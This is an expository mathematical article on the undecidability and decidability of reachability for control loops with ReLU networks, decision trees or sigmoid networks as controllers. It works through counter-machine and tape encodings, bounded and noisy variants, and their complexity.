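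The second layer handles the zero tests. For DEC(0) we use max(c_0 − a_ℓ, 0), as before. For JZ(0, ℓ′) we use max(a_ℓ − c_0, 0), which is 1 if the machine is on line ℓ with an empty counter, and 0 otherwise. At most one indicator is 1 at a time, so a single neuron can apply all the changes to a counter. For the seven-line program, the second layer is

c_0′ = max(c_0 + a_0 + a_1 − a_3, 0)

c_1′ = max(c_1 + a_4, 0)

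s = max(pc + a_0 + a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4 − 3a_5, 0)

g_2 = max(a_2 − c_0, 0)

and the output layer returns both counters and pc′ = s + 3g_2. At (2, 0, 2), for example, a_2 = 1, so s = 3 and g_2 = 1, and the new line number is 6, as it should be.

### One hidden layer in three dimensions

We need the second layer only to test the line and the counter together. A single layer can do this if we first combine them into one number, pc + k·c_0. Line numbers are at most k − 1, and any c_0 of 1 or more makes the combined number at least k, so it equals ℓ only if pc = ℓ and c_0 = 0.

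Write T for the function used in the indicator,

T(y) = max(y + 1, 0) − 2·max(y, 0) + max(y − 1, 0),

which is 1 at y = 0 and 0 at every other whole number. Then

z_ℓ = T(pc + k·c_0 − ℓ)

is 1 exactly when the machine is on line ℓ and counter 0 is empty. (This z_ℓ includes the test for the line, unlike the one in the original JZ gadget.) DEC subtracts a_ℓ − z_ℓ from the counter, and JZ adds a_ℓ + (ℓ′ − ℓ − 1)z_ℓ to the line number. The whole seven-line program becomes

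c_0′ = c_0 + a_0 + a_1 − a_3 + z_3

c_1′ = c_1 + a_4

pc′ = pc + a_0 + a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4 − 3a_5 + 3z_2.

Every term on the right is a weighted sum of neurons in one hidden layer. At (2, 1, 1) the packed number is 9, so z_2 = T(7) = 0 and the program continues to line 3. At (2, 0, 2) the packed number is 2, so z_2 = T(0) = 1 and the program jumps to line 6.

The test must multiply the counter rather than the line number. If we tested for pc = 2 and c_0 = 0 by checking whether c_0 + 7·pc = 14, the check would also succeed on line 1 with c_0 = 7 and on line 0 with c_0 = 14. A factor larger than 7 would only move these false matches to larger counter values, which the machine may still reach.

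A program of k lines needs at most 3k + 5 hidden neurons: k + 1 each for pc, pc + k·c_0 and pc + k·c_1, and two carriers for the counters. The proof by induction is the same as for the original network, except that it also uses the fact that pc stays between 0 and k − 1 in every run.

| Version | Hidden layers | State variables | Hidden neurons for the seven-line program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 6 | 3 | 74 |
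| Stacked layers with modulo-7 counter | 1 | 84 | 84 |
| Two-layer version | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| Packed zero test | 1 | 3 | 14 |

So reachability is undecidable even for ReLU networks that have one hidden layer, three inputs, three outputs and whole-number weights. The fixed network for the universal machine U can have this shape too.

In effect, the hidden layer stores the program as a lookup table and interpolates linearly between the entries. *Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions* (2026) treats the instruction table of a Turing machine in the same way, and simulates the machine by iterating a ReLU network of depth 4. Simulating a machine with tapes can reduce the number of dimensions further. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon (1994), in *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems*, showed that iterated piecewise-linear maps can perform universal computation in two dimensions,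 but they needed more complex maps to do so in one.

### Plants that do more than copy

A network can make many ordinary plants behave like the copying plant. This addresses the objection that the copying plant is unrealistic because no physical system jumps to whatever state its controller outputs.

Take the plant x′ = x + u, which adds the control input to the state. The toy cruise control in the first section had a plant of this kind with one state variable. If N is the network for a program, we use the controller

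u = N(x) − x.

The next state is then x + N(x) − x = N(x), as with the copying plant. The new controller is a ReLU network with the same hidden layers as N, because the carriers already deliver x to the output layer. It is a little simpler than N, since the subtraction removes the first term on each right-hand side of the one-layer formulas above and the controller outputs only the changes.

The same cancellation works for a linear plant x′ = Ax + Bu, if B is a square matrix with an inverse. The controller

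u = B⁻¹(N(x) − Ax)

gives x′ = Ax + N(x) − Ax = N(x). If A and B have rational entries, so does B⁻¹, and the network's weights stay rational. For instance, suppose that friction removes a tenth of every state variable in each step and that inputs have only half their nominal effect, so x′ = 0.9x + 0.5u. Then the controller is u = 2N(x) − 1.8x.

The plant can be fixed in advance. For any linear plant of this kind with at least three state variables, no algorithm can decide reachability for all ReLU controllers of that plant. If the plant has more than three, the extra variables can stay at 0.

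Most real plants have fewer inputs than states, so B has no inverse. A motor changes a speed directly, but it changes a position only by way of the speed. These plants need a further argument, and for some of them a short one is enough. Imagine a drone whose state consists of three positions p and three speeds v, and whose three inputs u are accelerations. With one time unit between decisions,

v′ = v + u, p′ = p + v + ½u.

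The controller u = N(v) − v does not use the positions. It runs the program in the three speeds, with the line number in the first and the counters in the other two. The resulting flight has no practical purpose, but the first speed reaches k − 1 exactly when the program halts. The method works for every linear plant in which three inputs can set three state variables independently, whatever the other state variables do.

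This method fails when the plant has only one or two inputs, because the controller can't set the line number and both counters in one step. The mountain car, for example, has only an accelerator. No argument could prove undecidability for all such plants, because reachability is easy to decide for some of them, such as a plant that ignores its input and always moves to state 0.

For some plants, reachability is undecidable even without a controller. Koiran and Moore (1996), in *Closed-form Analytic Maps in One and Two Dimensions Can Simulate Turing Machines*, proved this for functions made of finitely many trigonometric terms. Their maps simulate a Turing machine in real time in two or more dimensions, but exponentially slower in one dimension. *Analytic one-dimensional maps and two-dimensional ordinary differential equations* (2021) removed this slowdown and, unlike Koiran and Moore, made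 the simulation robust to small perturbations.

### Decision trees as controllers

Engineers sometimes replace a trained network with a decision tree, which is easier to read. Each inner node compares one state variable with a constant, as in x_i ≤ c, and each leaf contains a fixed control input. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) proves, again with a two-counter machine, that reachability is also undecidable for systems with these controllers.

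Schilling and colleagues use the plant x′ = x + u, which keeps the counters in its state, so the tree only has to output the changes. The copying plant would not work here because a tree has finitely many leaves. After one step, the plant could be in only finitely many states, and an algorithm could decide reachability by following all of them until they repeat.

In the tree for the seven-line program, six tests (pc ≤ 0, pc ≤ 1 and so on) find the current line. The leaf for INC(0) on line 0 adds (1, 1, 0) to (pc, c_0, c_1). JZ(0, 6) on line 2 needs one more test, c_0 ≤ 0, with a leaf that adds (4, 0, 0) if c_0 is zero and another that adds (1, 0, 0) if it isn't. DEC(0) also needs an extra test, so the tree has nine leaves. A tree can switch abruptly at a threshold, so it doesn't need the sloping functions that a ReLU network does. The instruction list in the 2023 paper lacks an unconditional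 jump, but a single leaf can add one, such as a leaf for GOTO(2) on line 5 that adds (−3, 0, 0).

The proof also works in continuous time. Between two decisions, the state moves in a straight line from one configuration to the next, so pc passes through fractions and the numbers of other lines. This doesn't affect the tree, which reads the state only at fixed times. But if pc passed through the target value between two lines, the system would reach the target even though the machine hadn't halted. Schilling and colleagues prevent this by numbering the lines from 1 and making STOP lead to pc = 0, so pc can't cross the target value when it moves between two lines.

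For a bounded number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. To show this, Schilling and colleagues simulate a Turing machine restricted to the part of the tape containing its input, with one state variable for each cell. The number of steps can be exponential, but counting them takes little memory.

Particular trees can still be verified. Schilling and colleagues verified a tree with five nodes that balances a pole on a moving cart. Their tool computes a set that encloses all the states the system can reach, and splits it wherever it crosses one of the tree's thresholds. Eventually the tool found no new combinations of the pole's angle and angular velocity, the only variables the tree uses, which proved that the pole stays up forever. *VESPA* (2026) similarly splits boxes of states into one piece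 for each leaf they overlap, and verifies a tree over a fixed number of steps.

### Smooth activation functions

Many networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, such as the sigmoid, e^x/(e^x + 1), which rises from 0 to 1, and tanh, which rises from −1 to 1. The argument by cases doesn't work for these functions, because a smooth neuron doesn't have two linear cases. As a result, even the question about a single pass is open.

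That question is closely related to an old problem in logic. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides the truth of every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison. In the 1950s he asked whether there is still such an algorithm if the statements may also contain the exponential function. Nobody knows. If there is, it can also answer every question about one pass through a sigmoid network, because y = e^x/(e^x + 1) says the same as

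(e^x + 1)·y = e^x.

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved the converse for networks that mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common function called NLReLU, which is ln(max(x, 0) + 1). An algorithm that answers every one-pass question about these networks would solve Tarski's problem. The main task is to express multiplication, although a network can only multiply by fixed weights. Logarithms turn products into sums, and for x between 0 and 1,

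ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(x + 1),

where σ is the sigmoid. At x = ½, the right-hand side is 0 − 1.0986 + 0.4055 = −0.6931, which is ln ½. A network cannot compute the inverse functions σ⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹, but it doesn't have to. The verification question asks whether suitable inputs exist, so we can ask for an input a with σ(a) = x, and this a is σ⁻¹(x).

The formula uses NLReLU for its last term, and Isac and colleagues don't yet know how to avoid it. The open question could therefore be easier than Tarski's for networks that contain only sigmoids. The one-pass problem is known to be decidable for networks with a single hidden layer of sigmoids.

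With sigmoids, an algorithm searching for a bad state can still compute runs from rational starting points to more and more digits. If some run ends strictly inside the target, the algorithm will eventually find one that does, but it may never reach an answer if the runs only touch the target's edge.

Allowing a tolerance removes the difficulty for a single pass through the network. Bournez and colleagues require the answer "yes" if some output lies within δ of the target and "no" if none lies within 2δ. Either answer is acceptable in the remaining cases. This version is NP-complete for the sigmoid, tanh and most other activation functions in use, even if no hidden layer has more than six neurons.

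Allowing a tolerance does not make reachability decidable when the number of passes is unlimited. In *The Dynamic Universality of Sigmoidal Neural Networks*, Kilian and Siegelmann (1996) constructed a fixed network with the activation function 2/(1 + e^(−x)) − 1 that simulates every Turing machine. The starting values of its neurons encode the machine and its input. If the machine halts, the output of one neuron eventually exceeds ¾. If it doesn't, that output stays below ¼ forever. No algorithm can tell the two cases apart for every starting state, even with the wide gap between ¼ and ¾.

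The construction with sigmoid neurons is much harder than the one with ReLUs. A sigmoid neuron that should be inactive still adds a small error, where a ReLU gadget would add exactly 0, and over a long run these errors could destroy the stored data. Kilian and Siegelmann dealt with this by keeping the part of the network that controls the computation idle most of the time. They store numbers in the timing of alarm clocks. A clock represents n if it goes off n time units after a reference clock, and delaying it by one unit adds 1. When a clock goes off, the control becomes active for a few steps and changes some clocks if necessary. While the control is idle, the neurons that store the last command settle back towards one of two stable values, so their errors shrink again.

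Some of the weights in this network are solutions of an equation involving the exponential function. Kilian and Siegelmann conjectured that rational weights are enough, but didn't prove it. Their theorem therefore shows that reachability is undecidable for sigmoid networks if we may describe a weight by a program that computes its digits. It leaves the question open for such networks with rational weights, the kind an engineer would store in a file.

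## Bounded states and whole regions of starting points

The construction's counters can still grow without limit, whereas the speeds, angles and positions of real systems stay within bounds. It also starts from exactly (0, 0, 0), whereas engineers want to verify a controller for a range of starting states. We can bound the state just by storing the counters differently. Allowing a region of starting states is harder, because the network doesn't simulate the machine correctly when a counter starts between two whole numbers.

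### Counters inside a unit cube

We can store a counter with value c as x = 2^(−c). An empty counter is then 1, and the values 1, 2 and 3 become ½, ¼ and ⅛. Adding 1 to the counter halves x. Subtracting 1 doubles it, except that an empty counter has to stay at x = 1. If a is the indicator of the instruction's line, the operations are

INC: x′ = x − max(x/2 − (1 − a), 0)

DEC: x′ = x + max(min(x, 1 − x) − (1 − a), 0)

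zero test: z = max(2x − 1, 0).

A ReLU network can compute the minimum because min(x, 1 − x) = x − max(2x − 1, 0) = x − z. DEC can therefore reuse the zero test's neuron. The results for a = 1 are as follows.

| c | x | x′ after INC | x′ after DEC | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | ½ | ¼ | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | ¼ | ⅛ | ½ | 0 |

When a = 0, both gadgets subtract 1 inside the ReLU. Neither x/2 nor min(x, 1 − x) exceeds ½, so the ReLU outputs 0 and x doesn't change. This is Siegelmann and Sontag's switch again, which works here because x never exceeds 1.

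The line number has to fit into the cube too, so we store p = pc/(k − 1). The first layer multiplies p by k − 1, the output layer divides by it again, and STOP is at p = 1. For the seven-line program, the counters change according to

x_0′ = x_0 − max(x_0/2 − 1 + a_0 + a_1, 0) + max(x_0 − z_0 − 1 + a_3, 0)

x_1′ = x_1 − max(x_1/2 − 1 + a_4, 0).

The run starts at (0, 1, 1), continues with (1/6, ½, 1) and (1/3, ¼, 1), and reaches (1, 1, ¼) after 11 passes. Counter 0 is then empty and counter 1 contains 2, as before. Two hidden layers are enough, since the first can compute the zero tests alongside the counts for the line indicators. The proof by induction doesn't change, so reachability is undecidable even for systems whose state never leaves the unit cube [0, 1]³.

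The proof now needs unlimited precision instead of unlimited size. The number 2^(−c) has c binary digits after the point, while the whole number c has only about log₂ c binary digits. Packing a tape with ten 1s into a counter gave a value of about 9 × 10^307, and x would need that many digits. The smallest positive number in standard double-precision arithmetic is 2^(−1074), so an ordinary program could not represent a counter above 1074 this way.

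### A start slightly above zero

A single point is a polyhedron, so the theorem is correct as it stands. But a verifier usually receives a box, such as all speeds from 20 to 28, and the problem could become decidable if the initial set had to have some width. The proof above doesn't rule this out, because most points in a box are not configurations of any machine.

A program of two lines shows what can happen at such points:

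0 JZ(0, 0); 1 STOP.

Counter 0 is empty, so the machine jumps from line 0 to line 0 forever. Suppose we start Schilling and Zimmermann's network for this program at (0, δ, 0), with δ between 0 and 1. There is only one gadget, and the output layer has nothing to subtract. For pc between 0 and 1, the network computes

a_0 = 1 − pc

z_0 = 1 − δ

g_0 = max(z_0 + a_0 − 1, 0) = max(1 − δ − pc, 0)

pc′ = pc + a_0 − g_0.

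As long as pc is at most 1 − δ, the difference a_0 − g_0 is exactly δ, so each pass raises pc by δ. Once pc is above 1 − δ, g_0 is 0 and the next pass takes pc to 1. After n passes, therefore,

pc = min(1, nδ).

With δ = 0.3, the line number goes through 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1. For any δ > 0, the system reaches STOP after about 1/δ passes, which is a thousand passes for δ = 0.001 and a billion for δ = 10^(−9). Among the starts (0, δ, 0) with δ ≥ 0, only the one with δ = 0 is safe.

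The zero test causes this drift because it outputs 1 − δ when a counter holds δ. Each jump back to line 0 therefore falls short by δ, and these errors add up. Our other networks drift twice as fast, by 2δ per pass. The network with a single hidden layer does so because it tests pc + 2c_0, and the network in the unit cube does so when it starts from x_0 = 1 − δ with δ < ½.

If the initial set is the segment 0 ≤ c_0 ≤ 0.001, the target is reachable in this control system even though the machine never halts. The reduction then fails, because deciding reachability would no longer decide whether the machine halts.

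### Sending the whole region to one point

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2025) note in *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks* that simulations with other kinds of functions can round the counters to whole numbers in every pass by using x − 0.2·sin(2πx), which moves 3.1 to about 2.98, for example. A ReLU network can't imitate this function around every whole number. It has finitely many linear pieces, so beyond some point its output as a function of one counter is a straight line.

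Continuity is a more basic obstacle. If a continuous function maps every point of a box to a valid configuration, it must map them all to the same one. As we move in a straight line from one point of the box to another, the output must change continuously, and it can't get from one valid configuration to a different one without passing through points that aren't valid configurations.

Sending the whole box to one configuration is already enough to prove undecidability. Let N be the unit-cube network for a program, with the start s = (0, 1, 1). We add a fourth state variable f, which may start anywhere from ½ to 1 and is 0 from then on. The new network first computes

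t = min(2f, 1) = 2f − max(2f − 1, 0),

which is 1 in the first pass and 0 in all later ones. The next value of f is 0, and the next values of the other three variables are

max(N_i(p, x_0, x_1) − t, 0) + t·s_i, for i = 1, 2, 3.

N's outputs lie between 0 and 1 at every point of the cube, including points that are not configurations. INC and DEC keep the counters in that range, and at a fractional line number the new pc is a weighted average of line numbers. So in the first pass, subtracting t = 1 makes each ReLU output 0, and the next state is exactly s. From the second pass on, t = 0 and the system runs the program.

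The initial set is now the box with p, x_0 and x_1 between 0 and 1 and f between ½ and 1. Some of its points already have p = 1, so the target must restrict f as well as p. We require p ≥ 1 − 1/(2k), which puts the line number close enough to STOP, and f between 0 and ¼, and let the counters range from 0 to 1. Both sets are then boxes with some width in every direction, and the system gets from the initial set to the target exactly when the program halts. The problem therefore remains undecidable even if the initial set must have some width.

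But this controller discards its starting point, so all starts share the same run. In practice we want to know whether *any* start in the region leads to an unsafe state. To encode this question, the region must contain many different inputs for the machine, and the points between them must not cause false alarms. *Iterated Narrow Networks*, the November 2026 paper by Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, does this with tapes.

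### Tapes as points in a square

Two numbers, one for each side of the head, can describe the whole tape of a Turing machine. This encoding leads to an undecidability theorem that the survey *Undecidable problems* (2012) traces to Cristopher Moore in 1990. Given a function of the plane made of finitely many affine pieces with rational coefficients, and a rational starting point, no algorithm can decide in every case whether repeatedly applying the function leads to the origin.

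Koiran and colleagues came to such functions from recurrent neural networks, which amount to iterated piecewise-linear maps in many dimensions. According to *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023), their 1994 paper on universality in two dimensions seems to be the first to explicitly mention the reachability problem for piecewise affine maps. It left the one-dimensional problem open, and in 2023 the problem was still open even for maps with only two pieces.

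We can again use the base-4 encoding from the gadgets of Bournez and colleagues to write each half of the tape as a number, here with the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. In ordinary binary, the tapes 0111… and 1000… would both become ½. Other pairs of digits, such as 0 and 2, would also leave the gap that a continuous function needs, but using 1 and 3 leaves 0 free to mark a missing symbol.

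To read the first digit of x and then remove it, the network computes

lead(x) = 1 + 8·max(x − ½, 0) − 8·max(x − ¾, 0)

shift(x) = 4x − lead(x).

For example, the tape 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 55/64. Then lead(x) = 1 + 23/8 − 7/8 = 3, and shift(x) = 220/64 − 3 = 7/16, which is 0.13 in base 4. To put a digit d in front of a number x, the network computes (x + d)/4. When the head moves, one half of the tape loses its first digit and the other half gains it. Ten cells take ten base-4 digits, so this encoding needs much less precision than counters do.

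In 2025, Bournez and colleagues showed that a ReLU network with three neurons in each hidden layer can carry out a Turing machine step in this encoding. Two neurons carry the two halves of the tape, with the machine's internal state stored as extra digits at the front of one half. The third neuron does the arithmetic. One typical operation is "if l is between ¼ and ½, replace it by 4l − 1", and the network implements it as

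A(l) = max(4l − 1, 0) − (3/2)·max(8l − 4, 0) + 8·max(l − 5/8, 0).

A(l) is 0 up to ¼, rises to 1 at ½, falls back to 0 at 5/8 and stays there. It falls within the gap between ½ and ¾, which contains no valid encodings. The paper leaves open whether two neurons per layer would suffice, and suggests that the answer may depend on the unsolved problem in one dimension.

Approximate arithmetic would not be good enough for an unlimited number of steps, because removing a digit multiplies both the number and any error in it by 4. An error of 10^(−12) grows larger than 1 after 20 removals.

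### A coordinate that flags invalid starts

The 2025 network is correct only on valid encodings, whose digits are all 1 or 3. A random number between 0 and 1 has only such digits in its first n places with probability 2^(−n), so the probability that all its digits are valid is zero. The continuity argument also applies to tapes. Where two valid encodings first differ, one has a 1 and the other a 3, and the numbers between them with a 2 in that place encode nothing. So if a continuous function maps every starting point in a region to a valid tape, it must map them all to the same one.

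In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues let the invalid starts run and mark them. Their state has four coordinates:

- x_1 stores the tape to the left of the head.
- x_2 stores the machine's state and the rest of the tape.
- x_3 is scratch space.
- x_4 is a flag that starts at 0.

The flag relies on a gadget that checks one digit. If y is 4 times the number to be checked, a first digit of 1 puts y between 1 and 2, and a 3 puts it between 3 and 4. The gadget computes

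err(y) = max(1 − y, 0) + max(½ − |y − 5/2|, 0).

The first term is positive when the digit is 0, and the second when it is 2. Both terms are 0 for valid digits. The number ½ can be written in base 4 as 0.2 or 0.1333…, and the gadget accepts it as 0.1333…. The 2025 paper writes an empty cell as the digit 0, which this gadget would reject, so here every cell has to contain a bit. A tape of 0s is then 0.111… in base 4, or ⅓.

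In each pass, the network first computes the largest of three errors: one for the first digit of x_1, one for the first tape digit of x_2, and one for the stored machine state. Call the result ε. The network then sets

x_4′ = max(x_4, ε) = x_4 + max(ε − x_4, 0)

and only after that simulates the machine. The flag can never decrease, so a single invalid digit marks the run permanently. The target requires both the machine's accepting state and x_4 = 0.

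If x_1 starts at ⅛, which is 0.02 in base 4, then err(4·⅛) = err(½) = ½. So x_4 rises to ½ in the first pass, and the run can never enter the target, whatever the simulation does with the invalid digit afterwards.

A start of x_1 = 45/128, or 0.1122 in base 4, passes the first check. If the machine moves its head two cells to the left, x_1 becomes 13/32 and then 5/8. The first digit is now a 2, so the next check gives err(5/2) = ½ and sets the flag. If the machine accepts without going that far, the flag remains 0, but the acceptance is still genuine. The machine never read the invalid digits, so we can replace them with 1s and get a valid tape on which it does exactly the same.

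Checking each digit only when the head reaches it also keeps the network small. No ReLU network can output 0 on exactly the valid encodings, because the points where it outputs 0 always form a finite union of polyhedra. But one pass through the network can check the first digit, and the machine's movements bring later digits to the front.

Bournez and colleagues thus obtain, for every Turing machine, a network of width 4 (at most four neurons in each hidden layer) that maps [0, 1]⁴ to itself. From a valid encoding, its iterates simulate the machine exactly. From any start with x_4 = 0, the flag remains 0 for as long as every digit the machine reads is a 1 or a 3 and the stored state is valid. It follows that reachability is undecidable for iterated networks of width 4, even if the initial and target sets are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. (With a limit on the number of passes, the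 same construction gives NP-completeness or NEXP-completeness, depending on how we write the limit.)

The undecidability proof in the paper's main text doesn't need the flag because its initial box is a single point, the encoding of the empty tape. A second version, in the appendix, starts from a region where x_1 can be anything from 0 to 1, x_2 can be any number that begins with the code of the machine's initial state, and x_3 and x_4 are 0. The question then becomes whether the machine accepts *some* tape, which is also undecidable.

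The theorem does not cover starting points close to a valid one. The flag may be tiny (x_1 = 0.24975 sets it to only 0.001), and the target has to exclude even that value. Versions of the question that allow a tolerance have to be analyzed separately.

### Flagging counters

A flag can repair the counter construction as well. In the unit-cube network, an invalid counter value causes trouble only when it is between ½ and 1, because everywhere else the zero test gives exactly 0 or 1. We add a variable w that starts at 0 and changes according to

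w′ = max(w, min(z_0, 1 − z_0), min(z_1, 1 − z_1)),

and require w = 0 in the target. Now let x_0 start anywhere from 0 to 1, with p = 0 and x_1 = 1.

Suppose x_0 starts at 0.3. As long as it stays at or below ½, every test shows counter 0 as non-empty, just as it would if x_0 had started at ¼, so the run goes through the same lines as the machine's run from c_0 = 2. If a DEC instruction takes x_0 to 0.6, the next pass sets the flag. The same reasoning works for every other invalid start above 0, with the next smaller power of ½ in place of ¼. If x_0 starts at 0, it behaves like a counter too large to empty in the time available.

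The system therefore reaches its target exactly when the machine halts from (0, n, 0) for some whole number n. Whether such an n exists is undecidable, because a program can begin by emptying counter 0, in which case it halts either from every n or from none.

In the two-line example, the harmful starting points, those with x_0 slightly below 1, now set the flag in the first pass and so can't enter the target. Starting points with x_0 ≤ ½ still reach STOP unflagged, which is correct because the machine halts at once when counter 0 is not empty.

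### Questions about every start in a box

Reachability requires only one starting point that leads to the target, while stability depends on every starting point. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) groups the 1994 theorem with results about a single run and, for stability, refers to the saturated linear systems of Blondel and colleagues. These systems have the form x′ = σ(Ax), where σ limits every entry to between −1 and 1, so their states enter the cube [−1, 1]^n after one step and never leave it.

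Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, used them to show that stability is undecidable for a common kind of industrial controller. Model predictive control (MPC) chooses each input by minimising a cost over the predicted future. Löfberg's simplest example looks only one step ahead. The plant is x′ = 2Ax + u, every entry of the next state must be between −1 and 1, and the cost is ‖u‖² + ‖x′‖². Since u = x′ − 2Ax, the cost equals

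‖x′ − 2Ax‖² + ‖x′‖² = 2‖x′ − Ax‖² + 2‖Ax‖².

The controller can influence only the first term on the right, so it chooses the point of the cube closest to Ax, which is σ(Ax). The closed loop is therefore the saturated system, whose stability remains undecidable when we restrict the starting points to the cube. The state is then bounded, and the starting points fill a full-dimensional region. By Korda's identity for σ, a ReLU network could compute the same control input, u = σ(Ax) − 2Ax.

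## Restrictions under which the question can be decided

The undecidability proofs assume that the loop can run forever, that numbers are exact, that there is no noise, and that the network can move nearby states far apart. Real controllers usually violate at least one of these assumptions. Dropping one often makes reachability decidable, but the resulting algorithm may be too slow to be practical or may require a further condition.

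### A limit on the number of steps

With the copying plant, we can decide whether the system can reach the target within T steps, because running T steps is the same as one pass through a deeper network. A "no" does not rule out reaching the target later.

The problem's complexity depends on whether T is written in unary or binary. The number 1,000,000 takes 1,000,000 marks in unary but only 20 digits in binary. Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input, so an algorithm that needs T² operations takes polynomial time if T is in unary and exponential time if T is in binary.

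Bournez and colleagues proved that for iterated ReLU networks of width 4, the bounded problem is NP-complete when T is written in unary and NEXP-complete when T is written in binary. NEXP is like NP, except that checking the certificate for a "yes" answer may take exponential time. Schilling had listed the complexity for a bounded number of steps as an open question in his 2023 talk, and this result answers it for the copying plant.

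The gap between the two classes comes from the length of the certificate. The certificate lists whether each neuron is active in each pass, so its length is proportional to T. That is polynomial in the input size if T is written in unary, but exponential if T is written in binary. We can't expect a shorter certificate in general, because the starting point itself may need that many digits. In the tape encoding, each step of the machine can bring a new digit of the starting point to the front, so a run of a million steps can depend on about a million digits.

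The binary result also rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, because NEXP is known to contain problems outside NP. Nobody has ruled one out for NP-complete problems.

If the initial set is a single point, we don't need to search for a starting point and can just run the network T times in exact arithmetic. This takes time polynomial in T because each pass adds only a limited number of digits.

For decision trees, the bounded problem is PSPACE-complete even though the number of steps can be exponential. PSPACE is contained in NEXP and may be smaller. The difference arises partly because a tree with the plant x′ = x + u adds one of finitely many fixed vectors in each step, so after 2^n steps the numbers in the state are only about n bits longer. A network that multiplies its state by 4 can add two bits in every step.

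For smooth activation functions, Bournez and colleagues have a result only when T is written in unary and a tolerance is allowed. If T is written in binary, their method would need doubly exponential precision, and they leave that case open.

### Numbers with finitely many digits

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so a system whose state consists of three 64-bit numbers has at most 2^192 states, about 6 × 10^57. Once a state recurs, the run repeats forever. A run therefore reaches the target in fewer than 2^192 steps or never, which makes reachability decidable in principle.

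Time is the obstacle to checking every state of a run, since 2^192 steps take about 2 × 10^41 years at a billion steps per second. The check needs little memory. We can run two copies of the system from the same start, with one taking two steps for every step of the other. The copies are eventually in the same state at the same time, and by then the faster one has visited every state of the run.

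Long before that, the network stops simulating the two-counter machine. A double-precision number has 53 significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2^53 = 9,007,199,254,740,992, but not 2^53 + 1. The sum 2^53 + 1 lies halfway between the representable numbers 2^53 and 2^53 + 2, and the standard rounding rule picks 2^53 because its 53rd significant binary digit is 0. So a counter at 2^53 stays there, however often the machine adds 1.

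The network for the seven-line program gets stuck even earlier if its output layer adds up the six gadget outputs before it subtracts five copies of the input. At c = 1,501,199,875,790,166, an INC should produce the sum 6c + 1. This is an odd number above 2^53, so it rounds to 6c, and subtracting 5c gives c again. The unit-cube version, which stores a counter c as x = 2^(−c), gets stuck at c = 53, where x/2 − 1 rounds to −1, so INC subtracts nothing from x.

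Reachability with fixed-precision numbers is PSPACE-complete when the number of state variables is not fixed. If the state consists of d numbers of b bits each, an algorithm can search for a bad state by guessing a starting state and running the loop, storing only the current state and a step counter that goes up to 2^(db). This takes polynomial memory. By Savitch's theorem, an algorithm that doesn't guess needs at most the square of that memory, which is still polynomial. The problem is also PSPACE-hard because ReLU networks, like decision trees, can simulate a Turing machine on a limited tape with one state variable per cell.

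Quantized neural networks compute with short whole numbers instead of real numbers. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) showed in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* that exactly verifying even a single pass through such a network is PSPACE-hard if the specification may use operations on strings of bits.

Rounding can also change the answer. Suppose the car in the toy cruise control closes half of the gap to 30 in each step, so that v′ = v + ½(30 − v). From v = 20, the exact speed after k steps is 30 − 10/2^k, which is always below 30. If the bad states are the speeds of 30 and above, the system is safe. In double precision, neighbouring numbers just below 30 are 2^(−48) apart. The gap shrinks to five times this spacing after 49 steps, then to two and to one, and in step 52 the speed rounds up to exactly 30. A correct safety proof for real numbers would therefore not hold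 for the program that runs in the car.

Someone could exploit this on purpose. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks whose behaviour depends on the order and precision of the floating-point operations. Every verifier it tested gave wrong results on these networks. Finite precision therefore makes the question decidable, but only for a model that reproduces the hardware's rounding.

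### Noise in every step

Rounding, sensors and motors all introduce small errors. Suppose these errors can shift each state variable by up to ε, at the start and after each step. We call a system robustly safe if, for some ε > 0, no run with errors up to this size reaches the target.

Fränzle's *Analysis of Hybrid Systems: An Ounce of Realism Can Save an Infinity of States* (1999) gave a procedure for proving the safety of systems that combine continuous motion with finitely many modes. The procedure can fail only on systems whose safety depends on there being no noise at all. Asarin and Bouajjani's *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems* (2001) proved corresponding results for several models, including piecewise-affine maps. In 2010, Bournez, Graça and Hainry extended these results to computable maps that stretch distances by at most a constant factor.

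For a ReLU network N that maps the unit cube to itself, the argument is short.

1. Divide the cube into small cells with sides of length s.
2. Draw an arrow from cell C to cell D if N maps some point of C into D. This is a question about a single pass, so an algorithm can answer it.
3. Look for a path along the arrows from a cell that contains a point of X_0 to one that contains a point of φ.
4. If there is no such path, answer "safe". Otherwise halve s and start again.

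The answer "safe" is correct because every run of the system follows the arrows. The procedure also stops if the system is robustly safe for some ε. Each arrow leaves a cell containing a point that N maps into the next cell. If we choose such a point in every cell but the last along a path to the target, and a point of φ in the last cell, then N maps each chosen point to within s of the next one. The chosen points therefore form a run with noise of at most s that reaches the target. Once s is at most ε, no such run exists, so there is no path to the target and the procedure stops.

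We can run this procedure in parallel with the search for a bad state. Reachability is therefore decidable for systems in the unit cube that are unsafe or robustly safe. This leaves only systems that are safe without noise but become unsafe with any amount of it, however small.

For a given ε, a single grid with s = ε is enough to establish correctly either that the system is safe or that noise of at most ε can drive it into the target. With three state variables and ε = 0.01, the grid has a million cells, and a smaller ε requires more. Blanc and Bournez (2024), in *Quantifying the Robustness of Dynamical Systems*, showed that polynomial memory is enough to decide reachability if the system tolerates noise of 2^(−p), where p is polynomial in the size of the input. A likely reason is that each grid cell can then be identified with only polynomially many digits.

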